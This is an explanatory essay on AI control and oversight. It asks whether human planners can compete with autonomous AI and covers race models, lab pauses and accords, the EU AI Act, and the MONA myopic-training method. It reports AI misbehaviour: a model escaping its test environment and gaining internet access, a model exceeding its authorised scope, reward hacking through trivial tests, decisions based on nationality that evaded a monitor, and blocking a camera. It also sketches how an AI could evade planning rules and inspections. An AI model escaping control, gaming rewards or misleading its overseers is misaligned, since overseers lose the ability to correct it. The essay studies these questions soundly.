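Human planning could also stay competitive even if AI has much better ideas than people do, as long as people can tell which ideas are good. Barak and Edelman point out that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. People took thousands of years to discover quantum mechanics, but undergraduates can now learn it.

David Lindner, a Google DeepMind researcher who helped develop the MONA training method, told the podcaster Daniel Filan that he finds it far easier to assess a research proposal than to come up with one. Students often bring him ideas that he wouldn't have had himself but thinks somebody should definitely pursue. He concludes that his feedback could train an AI to do research much better than he does, and that feedback from better researchers could improve it further. He doesn't claim that such an AI would match one trained successfully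 on final results.

Lindner is describing how easy it feels to judge proposals, not how accurate the judgments are, and a proposal that sounds excellent can still lead nowhere. He and Filan also discussed a case where the results are known, AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. People would not have chosen the move, but Lee took it seriously when he saw it, and commentators found it unusual without dismissing it. Filan added that some of the new opening moves discovered by Go programs look bad until a player follows them for about ten more moves, in a game that typically lasts about two hundred.

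So a strong player who looks a little way ahead can recognise many good moves he would never have found. Filan proposed measuring this effect by training a Go program on a good amateur's judgement and seeing how much better than the amateur it becomes. Lindner liked the idea. But Go would be a favourable test, because a player can work through ten more moves on a board in a few minutes, and the director can't do the same with ten more months of a product launch.

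A small calculation shows how much depends on the judge. Suppose an AI offers the director ten separate plans whose true quality follows a normal distribution. On average, the best of the ten is 1.54 standard deviations better than a typical plan. She can't see the true quality, so she rates the plans and takes the one she rates highest. If her ratings have a correlation of ρ with true quality, the plan she takes is on average

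ρ × 1.54

standard deviations better than a typical one. At a correlation of 0.6 she gains 0.92, and at 0.9 she gains 1.39. Someone who always picked the best plan would gain the full 1.54, so her imperfect judgement costs her 0.62 in the first case and 0.15 in the second. That shortfall is the alignment tax on her choice.

The figures overstate the autonomous planner's advantage, because it can't see the true quality either. If its ratings have a correlation of 0.9 with quality and the overseer's have 0.6, handing over the choice gains the firm 0.46. If a two-year launch is so unpredictable that the correlations fall to 0.5 for the AI and 0.4 for the overseer, the gain is 0.15. The two arguments support each other here, since an uncertain future makes both of them worse judges and may narrow the gap between them.

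Having more plans to choose from helps even a mediocre judge. The best of a hundred plans is on average 2.51 standard deviations better than a typical one. A director whose ratings have a correlation of 0.6 with the plans' true value would gain about 1.5 standard deviations, nearly as much as a perfect judge choosing from ten. But her shortfall relative to a perfect judge also grows, from 0.62 with ten plans to 1.0 with a hundred. A firm that uses AI to generate plans therefore gets more value from its director's judgement, but it also loses more through her mistakes, and she has to read a hundred plans.

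One of the two strong assumptions behind these results is that ratings and true quality are jointly normal, so that a higher rating means a proportionally better plan, even among the highest-rated plans. In practice, the highest-rated plan of a hundred may be the one the director misunderstood most.

The other assumption is that the proposals are honest. If developers reward the AI whenever she accepts a plan, it may learn that she likes plans that begin with American approval and sell through clinics, and write every proposal to fit that preference. Her ratings would then reflect how persuasive each proposal is. If the correlation between her ratings and the plans' true quality fell to 0.1, she would gain only 0.15, and a negative correlation would make her choice worse than picking a plan at random.

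Filan raised a subtler difficulty, which arises when a plan hands part of the work to something that pursues its own target, such as a computer program or another company. The director might correctly expect an outside sales agency to meet its target without seeing that it will do so by misleading customers. She would have no special reason to approve the plan if she couldn't foresee the sales, and she would refuse if she also foresaw the method. She goes wrong because she can predict the result but not the method. Lindner thought this combination less likely than either of the others, but agreed that overseers have to avoid it and said he had no general solution.

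### Improving the judge

Christiano proposes improving an overseer who judges poorly by having each AI help oversee its successor. The director could have AI helpers look up how long similar approvals took, test the assumptions in each sales forecast, and argue for and against every plan. If they raise the correlation between her ratings and the plans' true quality from 0.6 to 0.9, they remove three-quarters of the shortfall.

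Better AI help could also let the overseer intervene less often. Lindner told Filan that an AI's steps should be as long as possible without giving it the chance to cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people can't recover from. He often imagines an overseer who uses AI to help judge the work. If that help lets her assess a month's work as reliably as she now assesses a day's, the AI can work for a month before she has to check it. Lindner thinks experiments should determine how well such help works over different lengths of time.

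The obvious objection is that the helpers end up doing the planning. One reply to Barak and Edelman asked how easily this happens when a person has an AI adviser. In the example of the ten plans, suppose the director's own ratings have a correlation of 0.6 with true quality, the helper's have a correlation of 0.9, and their errors are independent. The most accurate way to combine the two gives the helper's ratings 88 per cent of the weight and raises the correlation only from 0.90 to 0.91. Her contribution improves the chosen plan by less than two hundredths of a standard deviation on average. A rival that left her out would lose almost no quality and would save the time she spends rating plans.

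She would still have to decide what counts as a good plan. Barak and Edelman suggest that the gut feelings of great chief executives are often about which figures matter most, for example whether to put market share ahead of this year's profit. The helpers can estimate what each plan would do to both, but somebody has to decide how much profit the firm should give up. Setting such priorities is a real part of planning, but a director who does only that has moved a long way towards giving an autonomous planner its goal and leaving it alone.

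It also matters whether the overseer can trust her AI helpers. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* says that humans arguably can no longer supervise AI reliably at scale, but that developers can still improve its alignment by using models to monitor other models. Barak explains elsewhere that a professor would be foolish to let one twin supervise the other's exam, yet companies regularly use one copy of a model to check another. He thinks this works because today's models basically do the task they are given, so a copy assigned to report on another copy does so. Using several monitors with different instructions can make the check more reliable.

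Barak names two ways this could fail. Models might develop goals that stay the same whatever job they have, or companies might replace their many separate agents with one that knows everything and talks to everyone. A firm that wanted the smoothest launch might be tempted by the second, since a single AI that remembers every supplier and meeting is easier to work with than a dozen that don't. His evidence is also about catching misbehaviour that has already happened, and nobody can check a sales forecast for two years from now in the same way.

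Eric Drexler, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), proposed an arrangement that would keep the helpers separate. He expected advanced AI to take the form of many services that each perform a limited task, with no need for a single agent to run everything. Some services would draw up competing plans, and people would choose among them. The director could get ten plans from unrelated systems, which should differ more than ten plans from one system. Choosing among similar plans helps less. If the quality of any two plans has a correlation of 0.75, because they share the same basic idea, the best of ten is on average only 0.77 standard deviations better than a typical one, half the advantage of ten unrelated plans. One service could also point out the weaknesses in another's proposal.

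A competing service that gets paid when the director picks its plan has a reason to make the plan look good. Drexler argued that developers don't have to train advisers this way, and can instead reward advice for the results it would produce if followed, giving no credit for persuading the client. That would help keep the proposals honest, but the results of a two-year launch take two years to arrive. The firm also sees results only for the plan it chose, so developers would have to rely on forecasts for the other nine.

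## The case that the cost is real but can be shared

Better advisers may narrow the gap between the director and an autonomous planner without closing it. Some people accept this but think rivals can agree to tolerate the remaining gap. If all ten hearing-aid makers kept human planners, their customers would wait longer for better hearing aids, but no firm would lose ground to another. But any one of the ten could then gain by quietly handing its planning to an AI.

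### A race between two developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem mathematically as a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

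A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, while at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. When µ is large, differences in ability usually decide who wins, so a team gains little by cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, every team chooses *s* = µ/(*en*), or full safety if that value is 1 or more.

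Suppose two developers use AI to run their research, and let *s* be the share of long-range decisions that people make. With µ and *e* both at 1, the formula gives *s* = 0.5, so each developer hands half its planning to AI and the chance of a disaster is 50 per cent. They stop there because neither would gain by lowering *s* slightly further. If one of them lowers *s* to 0.49, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point, which is worth 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 because only half of wins turn out well. But it would have won half the races anyway, and those wins are now one percentage point riskier, a loss of 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 that cancels the gain.

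If both left all their planning to people, they would slow down equally, so each would still win half the time. Every win would be a success, so each one's expected payoff would double, from 0.25 to 0.5.

Neither would stay there without an agreement, though. A developer that cut *s* to 0.8 while its rival stayed at 1 would win 68 per cent of the time. Its payoff would rise to 0.54, and its rival's would fall to 0.32. The rival would then cut *s* too, and step by step both would return to an *s* of 0.5.

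But with less hostility (*e* at 0.5), the same two developers choose full human planning without an agreement. They also do so with *e* at 1 if µ is 2, meaning that differences in ability are large compared with the speed lost to human planning. So an agreement has less to achieve when human planning slows developers down less.

More competitors usually make the race more dangerous. Less obviously, so does knowing who is ahead. With µ at 1, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

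| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

When capabilities are public, the leader takes just enough risk to discourage the runner-up from trying to overtake. It chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead. If *e* is 1, a lead of 0.2 lets it leave a fifth of its planning to people, while a team barely ahead can leave them almost none.

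The model treats the cost of safety as fixed. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, examines what happens when policy changes that cost through the price of computing power and subsidies for safety. A government that took this approach to human planning could help pay for overseers, so rivals would need to trust one another less.

Models differ on who suffers from a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same payoff of 0, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. In *To regulate or not* (2019), safe developers bear a cost and move more slowly, but only those who ignore the precautions face the risk. A firm that would suffer the harm itself has its own reasons to keep a human planner. If the hearing-aid maker's AI can ruin only the hearing-aid maker, the director may keep her job without any agreement between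 firms. The case for a shared rule is therefore stronger where the harm would spread.

Researchers disagree about whether fear of a shared disaster could end the race by itself. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), rivals keep racing no matter how large the catastrophe would be. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which racing can continue forever when risk is low but not when it is high. In their model, hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain, whereas in the 2013 model ignorance made everyone safer. Fudenberg and Koh's result seems to better fit companies that compete year after year, since a firm that can't tell whether its rival has slowed down has little reason to stay slow.

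The 2013 model also omits any loss from delay. A success is worth 1 whenever it comes, so two developers lose nothing by slowing down together. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* treats discounting, the preference for having benefits sooner, as a separate part of the pressure to race. An agreement among rivals would not remove that preference. Christiano's guess that the alignment problem would be about a third as large without competition also suggests that ending competition would not remove the whole problem.

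### What developers have done

OpenAI has twice paused training without waiting for its rivals. In August 2026 it paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. In September it again paused the training of its most capable models, after one of them got limited internet access through a configuration error. The Insider, in *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*, dates the restart to 1 October. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company announced on 23 October that it had resumed training with internet access barred.

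OpenAI also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to a separate Reuters story, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI later wrote that the September pause came at a "real competitive cost", and that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards, as NDTV Profit reported in *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

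So a leading developer will accept some delay on its own, which suggests that the race is less intense than in the model's worst case. But both pauses followed incidents, and OpenAI was partly repairing its own security, which it would have had some reason to do even with no competitors and no interest in sharing the burden.

Anthropic's record is mixed. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, took effect in February 2026 and dropped an earlier pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to how the leader behaves in the race model, where it can take only as many safety precautions as its lead allows.

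In November, Anthropic nevertheless delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that no incident prompted the delay. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead, and Amodei calls the delay very substantial in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

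The delay may have set Anthropic back by less than that. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continued and would make up some of the lost time. A critical blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, points out that outsiders cannot audit the pause because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. The post still accepts that Anthropic moved something, because the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

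The clearest proposals for sharing the cost came from the companies. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on standards and limits, and that governments then seek wider agreement, including with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for shared standards. According to a passage quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, these standards would allow progress "without putting those who exercise greater caution at a competitive disadvantage".

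OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported Amodei's first essay and promised to admit evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk also endorsed the idea, but thought that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. A company that did this could still use its best planner for its own affairs.

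Others distrusted Amodei himself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should police itself and observes that Amodei's company is currently winning the race he wants to slow. A leader stands to gain from an agreement that preserves the current ranking. Agreements among rivals to go slower also resemble a cartel, and Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. That support was missing in September, when President Trump rejected a slowdown and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development, according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

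The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, is the nearest thing to an agreement in the United States. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page of voluntary commitments to monitor models, employ internal teams to check the monitoring, hire outside auditors and have independent board committees review the results. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, although Trump called it "morally binding".

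The accord now has some target dates. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the month. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and would aim for a first board review by the same day, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The dates will make it easier to see which companies have kept their word, but there is no stated penalty for missing them.

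In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei asks for legislation, instead of relying on promises, to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version, which exempts safety work. OpenAI's less definite proposal would require developers to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each capability threshold. But as Diario TI points out in *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, it does not specify who would verify this or what would happen to developers that refused.

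None of these measures requires human planning. A developer could honour every pause, admit evaluators, sign the accord and still let an AI decide what the company should research for the next five years. Amodei's waiting period comes closest in practice, because it keeps the newest model out of capability research for a while, but an older model could do the planning in the meantime. OpenAI's proposed limit on how far AI may surpass people would help indirectly. Christiano thought users had to be roughly the intellectual peers of their AI systems to guide them well, and such a limit might keep them at that level, though it would not require them to keep guiding.

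### What a rule on planning would have to say

Lawmakers who wanted to require human planning would have to define which decisions belong to people, because no sharp line separates long-range decisions from the rest. They might forbid an AI to commit a firm for more than six months unless a person had chosen that course over others. But an AI could then arrange a two-year supply deal as eight quarterly contracts, each within the limit, at prices that made it foolish to stop after the first. The rule would have to cover the whole series, and somebody would have to recognise that the contracts were connected.

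The rule would also have to specify how much the person must do. If choosing among six AI-written plans is enough, an AI could offer one serious plan and five bad ones. If approving each step is enough, lawmakers must decide whether a model trained to imitate the director may approve steps for her. They could avoid these questions by requiring her to write the plan herself, but that would hurt competitiveness the most.

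Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera, the article generally requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

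The hearing-aid firm could meet these conditions with an autonomous planner. The director would need a clear display, a course on over-reliance and a way to halt the system, while the AI chose the regulator, the chip maker and the sales channel. Article 14 lets her reject the plan but doesn't oblige her to make one, compare alternatives or form her own view of what the plan would lead to. She could be an approver on Feng and colleagues' scale, hearing from the agent only when it needs something from her.

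In any case, the article would probably not apply to her launch. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that screens job applicants, so it could cover hiring the sales force, but not general business planning. Companies also don't have to comply yet, because an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to certain EU safety laws (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). Until the duties apply, there will be no enforcement cases to show how much independent judgement regulators expect of an overseer.

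### Checking who made the plan

Suppose two hearing-aid makers each give an inspector the same document, a launch plan signed by the firm's director. One director spent three weeks on it, rejected two alternatives and removed a risky step. The other signed it between meetings. The inspector can't tell from the document which director reviewed the plan carefully, and the second firm is three weeks ahead.

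The inspector could ask for drafts, rejected options and a record of the time each director spent. These would catch a careless firm, but a firm that expected the inspection could have its AI prepare the rejected options and suggest a few harmless edits for the director to make. An interview is harder to fake, though the AI could brief the director for that too. But a director who has studied the briefing well enough to defend the plan under questioning may now understand it, which is part of the rule's purpose.

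Another method is to test the overseer with plans that contain deliberate flaws. If a careful reader catches 60 per cent of them, she will miss five in a row only about 1 per cent of the time, while someone who signs without reading will miss all five. This could work well for stepwise approval, where the overseer makes hundreds of decisions a year, but an inspector would have very little to measure if a director chose one launch plan every two years. Inspectors can also plant only the flaws they know about, so the test is better at detecting inattention than poor foresight.

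Software can establish who authorised a piece of work. The Insider describes a system at OpenAI called Control Room, which gives every research task an identifier and blocks the model from answering unless the task has permission to run. Agentic tasks must also have an approved safety justification. A developer could extend this by requiring each task to belong to a plan that a named person had endorsed. Auditors could then find work outside any approved plan, though they still wouldn't know whether the person had thought about the plan or only clicked to approve it.

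Embedded evaluators could, in principle, watch the planning itself. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that the labs have not given them the full access they promised, because the labs have intellectual property to protect. Evaluators are likely to meet the most resistance over a company's plans for the next two years, which are among its most valuable secrets. OpenAI has decided to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Such capability figures could help rivals agree on thresholds, but they show who is ahead without showing who does the planning. In the 2013 model, public knowledge of capabilities also makes the race more dangerous than complete ignorance does.

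Evaluators can work inside a handful of AI companies but not inside every firm that buys an AI, so a rule for developers would be easier to police. Cohen and colleagues proposed one when they asked governments to forbid building long-term planning agents. Inspectors could then check training records for how long after an action its reward arrived, instead of trying to judge what a signature means. But the rule wouldn't control what customers do with the finished product. A hearing-aid maker could buy a model trained only on short tasks and write a simple program that prompts it every morning for the firm's next step.

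## What training on human foresight costs in capability

For developers who follow a rule against long-delayed rewards, the usual proposal is myopic training, which reinforces each action using only feedback on that action or the next few. An AI trained this way can still be useful on a two-year project, but only if the overseer's feedback reflects a judgment about where each action will lead. The overseer then has to supply the foresight that the AI would otherwise have learned from results.

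### Judging an email before the reply

The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that relying on human foresight in training is a serious handicap. If an AI sends an email to a chip maker, an overseer using myopic training must decide at once whether the email was good. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, she can give it a score of zero and reward the AI later, when the reply shows how well the email worked. The training algorithm then automatically assigns some of the credit to the email. Ngo made the same point about speeches, which are easier to judge after hearing the audience's reaction, and business ideas, which are easier to judge once somebody has tried them.

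An overseer who can't wait to see results has to understand in advance every method she wants the AI to learn. If the AI is building a rocket, she must give it credit for making a particular bolt months before anyone fits it, so she has to know that the rocket will need that bolt. Ngo concluded that she would have to be more intelligent than the AI, perhaps much more. AlphaGo's developers needed only a rule that identified the winner. Ngo thought the program would have taken years or decades longer if they had first had to understand the merits of each move.

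*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) had already described the problem in terms of credit assignment, or working out which earlier actions contributed to a later result. Users who rate the long-term value of each action do this work themselves, and the agents they train typically don't become strongly superhuman. Leike and colleagues preferred to have users judge outcomes and let the agent work out which actions led to them. They also thought it impractical for people to rate every action, because an agent could need weeks of continuous play to learn a single Atari game.

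Rohin Shah, later the senior author of the MONA paper, agreed with Ngo that the overseer takes on extra work. But he argued that somebody has to predict the long-term effects, since nobody can wait a hundred years to score an action, and he did not trust the AI to predict them with people's interests in mind. He also thought that small mistakes do less harm in ratings of actions than in a rule for scoring results. He gave the example of a boat-racing game in which an automatic reward led an AI to drive in circles, which a person rating its moves would not have approved of. Ngo answered that a person watching that closely could equally well have corrected the reward.

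Ngo had a mathematical reason for doubting that ratings are special. Let M(*s*, *a*) be the overseer's rating of action *a* in situation *s*. An ordinary far-sighted agent will come to prefer exactly the same actions if its reward is

R = M(*s*, *a*) − γ max M(*s*′, *a*′)

where *s*′ is the next situation, the maximum is over the actions available there, and γ is the weight the agent gives to the next step compared with this one. If the director rates signing the chip contract at 0.8 and the best step after it at 0.7, then with γ at 1 the reward for signing is 0.1. So any set of ratings that produces a safe agent has a matching set of rewards that would produce the same agent.

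Shah answered that the conversion throws away work the overseer has already done. From the overseer's rating of 0.8, the agent learns how good the contract is, whereas a far-sighted agent would have to rediscover this by adding up small rewards over many steps. Ngo granted that training on the ratings would work better than training on the converted rewards. He also said he would think better of myopic training if long-term credit assignment turned out to be a major bottleneck for reinforcement learning. Credit assignment could easily be a bottleneck in the hearing-aid launch, where an AI might take thousands of actions before it saw a year's sales figures, and would learn very little from them about which actions had helped.

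He also conceded that for plans lasting years or decades, waiting for results takes too long whatever the method, so the feedback has to include some forecasting. The handicap he described is therefore greatest where results arrive within minutes or weeks. A rival developer can't wait for a million product launches to finish either, but it can train its AI on replies to emails, test results and what happened in the month after each decision. An AI trained only on its overseer's forecasts would miss those lessons.

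Ngo also considered a compromise, in which the overseer waits to see what happened and then rates each action separately. This gives her the missing information, but the AI can gain by arranging for events to look good when she rates them. Shah put more hope in overseers who are slower than the AI but, with AI help, more capable. The AI could then surpass ordinary people without surpassing its overseer. By the end, they broadly agreed on where they differed. Shah thought people could often judge an action by habit and rules of thumb, while Ngo thought a competitive AI would need an overseer who estimated the action's consequences, and that she might as well look at the actual consequences.

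### How MONA rewards an action

Google DeepMind's MONA paper, from January 2025, turned Shah's side of the argument into a training method. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action with the highest expected value of

*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

where *r*₀ is the reward for the present action, *r*₁ the reward for the next one, and so on to the end of the task. A purely myopic agent maximises *r*₀ alone and has no reason to prepare for anything. A MONA agent maximises

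*r*₀ + *A*

where *A* is the overseer's forecast, made when the agent acts, of how much the action improves later prospects. The AI can still learn to lay groundwork for a distant goal, but only groundwork that the overseer believes in.

Suppose the hearing-aid firm's AI writes a customer survey and then designs a prototype, which is judged by the survey results. If it writes a thorough survey, the director rates the survey at 0.8 and the prototype later scores 0.6. If it writes an easy one, she rates it at 0.7 because it seems a little thin, but almost any prototype would score 1.0. Ordinary reinforcement learning with γ at 1 adds the two scores, giving 1.4 for the thorough survey and 1.7 for the easy one, so it trains the AI to write easy surveys. MONA compares only the director's ratings of the surveys, 0.8 and 0.7, so it trains the AI to write thorough ones. This works even if the director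 never notices the trick, as long as she rates the better survey slightly higher for whatever reason.

Developers can also choose an intermediate horizon, which Farquhar and colleagues call M-step myopia. An action gets credit for rewards over the next M steps, and the overseer's forecast covers everything after that. A horizon long enough to include the chip maker's reply would resolve Ngo's complaint about the email, but it would also reward any trick that pays off before the horizon ends. Longer horizons usually raise the agent's score, but in one three-step problem in the paper, an agent looking one step ahead earns 91 points, the most possible, while one looking two steps ahead earns −91.

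Two theorems in the paper concern how capable such an agent can be. If the forecasts are perfectly accurate about the best possible strategy, a MONA agent learns that strategy and loses no performance. If they instead reflect how well a particular expert would do from each point onwards, the agent does at least as well as the expert. It may do better, because it always picks the action that would leave the expert best placed, which the expert might not have thought of. So the overseer's judgement limits the agent, as it limits Arthur, but her own performance does not. The second theorem assumes that the forecasts match the expert's real prospects from every position, and nobody knows their own prospects that well two years before a launch ends.

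### Lower scores and better code

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three small tasks. Both methods received identical ratings. The only difference was that ordinary reinforcement learning passed later rewards back to earlier steps.

In the first task, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solved programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, and a fixed copy of the same model rated whether they were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. It then wrote a program, which earned points for passing those tests. The researchers trained on 649 problems, kept 500 others for evaluation, and ran each method ten times with different random seeds.

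After about 500 rounds of training, the agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning was writing the same trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list of numbers, it tested only a list that was already in order, then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent's program sorted the list. Ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher on the reward that the researchers measured during training, but MONA's programs did much better on separate high-quality tests that neither agent had seen.

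The two results are consistent because the measured reward gave full marks for passing easy tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the total reward over both steps, so it learned to use easy tests that made the second step effortless. MONA does not maximise that total and will almost always score lower on it. Here the extra points came from cheating, and giving them up improved the product. A firm whose measure of success is easy to game could therefore gain from this kind of training, even without an agreement with its rivals.

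The test favored MONA in some ways, though. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it that it was a bad programmer and should write incorrect solutions, to leave room for improvement. Without that instruction, ordinary reinforcement learning still taught the model to cheat, but MONA taught it nothing new. The experiment is better evidence that MONA avoids making a capable model worse than that it can make one more capable.

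Filan asked Lindner, one of the researchers, why MONA's agent had avoided easy tests, since an easy test can be correct. Lindner thought the model that rated the tests had probably favoured thorough ones slightly, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. He considered this realistic, because a person would also find ten identical tests odd. If the ratings had measured only correctness, MONA would have given the agent no reason to prefer thorough tests, and the outcome would have depended on which tests it already tended to write. The agent could also cheat within a single step by writing a program that listed the right answer to each test. MONA does not prevent this, so the researchers discouraged it with a penalty for long programs.

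In the second task, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. In the artificial data, the applicant's cash flow predicted the rewarded answer 70 per cent of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A right answer scored one point and a wrong one minus one, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while one that used it could average 1.

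Over five runs, MONA agents scored about 0.4, and agents trained in the ordinary way scored higher. A monitor looking for references to nationality penalised both kinds by less than 0.002 out of 1. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the ordinary agents' scores fell sharply and the MONA agents' scores stayed the same. The researchers wanted MONA agents to score lower, because they had built the data so that fair decisions earned fewer points. A lender that cared only about its score would count that gap as a loss.

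In the third task, an agent on a four-by-four grid had to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. The agent could score twice by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both in. With accurate forecasts and a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in a single box as intended, but with long horizons it blocked the camera.

This task shows most directly how poor foresight reduces performance. When the researchers added random errors to the forecasts, agents with short horizons failed more often, and longer horizons were needed to perform well. Even with large errors, agents performed well without cheating on at least one horizon. When cheating required more boxes, and so more steps, longer horizons were safe. A developer with a mediocre overseer could thus recover some capability by rewarding results a little further ahead. But the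 researchers could see which horizons were safe because they knew what the cheating looked like, and a developer who knew that could simply forbid it.

Another task showed no difference between the methods. Farquhar and colleagues had two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agents tried this during training but then settled into bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. The researchers attributed this to the difficulty of training several agents at once over long episodes, and left the task out of their main results.

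None of these tasks resembled a product launch. Two had only two steps, and the third lasted at most fifty moves on a tiny board. Lindner told Filan that the team had hoped for much more realistic demonstrations and started with more complex versions, but agents at the time didn't explore sensibly enough to learn from them. He expected the work to be much easier with newer models.

### Where the forecast comes from

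The capability lost under MONA depends heavily on how the overseer decides her ratings. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to do this, in roughly decreasing order of safety. The table applies each to the hearing-aid firm's chip contract.

| Source of the rating | What it means for the contract | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The overseer predicts how she would finish the project herself | The director asks whether the contract would help her run the rest of the launch | Excludes plans she couldn't carry out |
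| 2. The overseer predicts the action's value if the AI carries on | She asks whether it would help the AI run the rest | Excludes plans whose benefits she can't see |
| 3. A better forecaster predicts for her | A prediction market or research team estimates the effect on sales | It may foresee the sales without telling her that a trick produces them |
| 4. The overseer finishes the project, in a simulator or in reality | She runs the rest of the launch and rates the contract by the result | The AI can steer her into completing a trick unawares |
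| 5. The AI finishes the project in a simulator | She rates the contract by the simulated sales | Stops only tricks that rely on things the simulator lacks |
| 6. The AI finishes the project in reality | Actual sales settle the rating | Recreates ordinary reinforcement learning |

Methods further down the table give more weight to real or simulated results and less to the overseer's own understanding. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to raise the measured reward and reduce safety. They used the second method in their main experiments and think it will often be the right one. It is less restrictive than the first because, as Lindner argues, people find it easier to judge a plan than to invent one.

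They also tried something close to the fourth method on the loan task. They had a fixed copy of the model finish each case and used the result as the rating, instead of asking for a forecast. The agent's decisions soon depended on nationality again, even though it was still being trained one step at a time. So a developer can't recover the lost performance just by having another system check the results.

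The lower half of the table also has practical problems for long projects. Each rating takes two years if the launch is completed in reality, and completing it in a simulator requires a believable model of customers, regulators and competitors. A developer with such a simulator could also use it for ordinary reinforcement learning, and would probably get a more capable planner. The director's own forecasts, by contrast, are available on the day the AI acts.

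Having people rate each decision is expensive. Suppose a developer wants an AI to practise on 100,000 simulated launches with 200 decisions in each. At a minute per decision, the ratings would take about 333,000 hours, or 167 years of full-time work. Judging only the final result of each launch, at a minute each, would take less than one year. Lindner told Filan that MONA saves some computation because it doesn't pass rewards back through long tasks, but he agreed that the expense of collecting approval probably outweighs the saving. He had also seen MONA learn from fewer examples in some experiments, because rewarding a good first step led the agent to explore further from it. He considered MONA's overall efficiency an open question.

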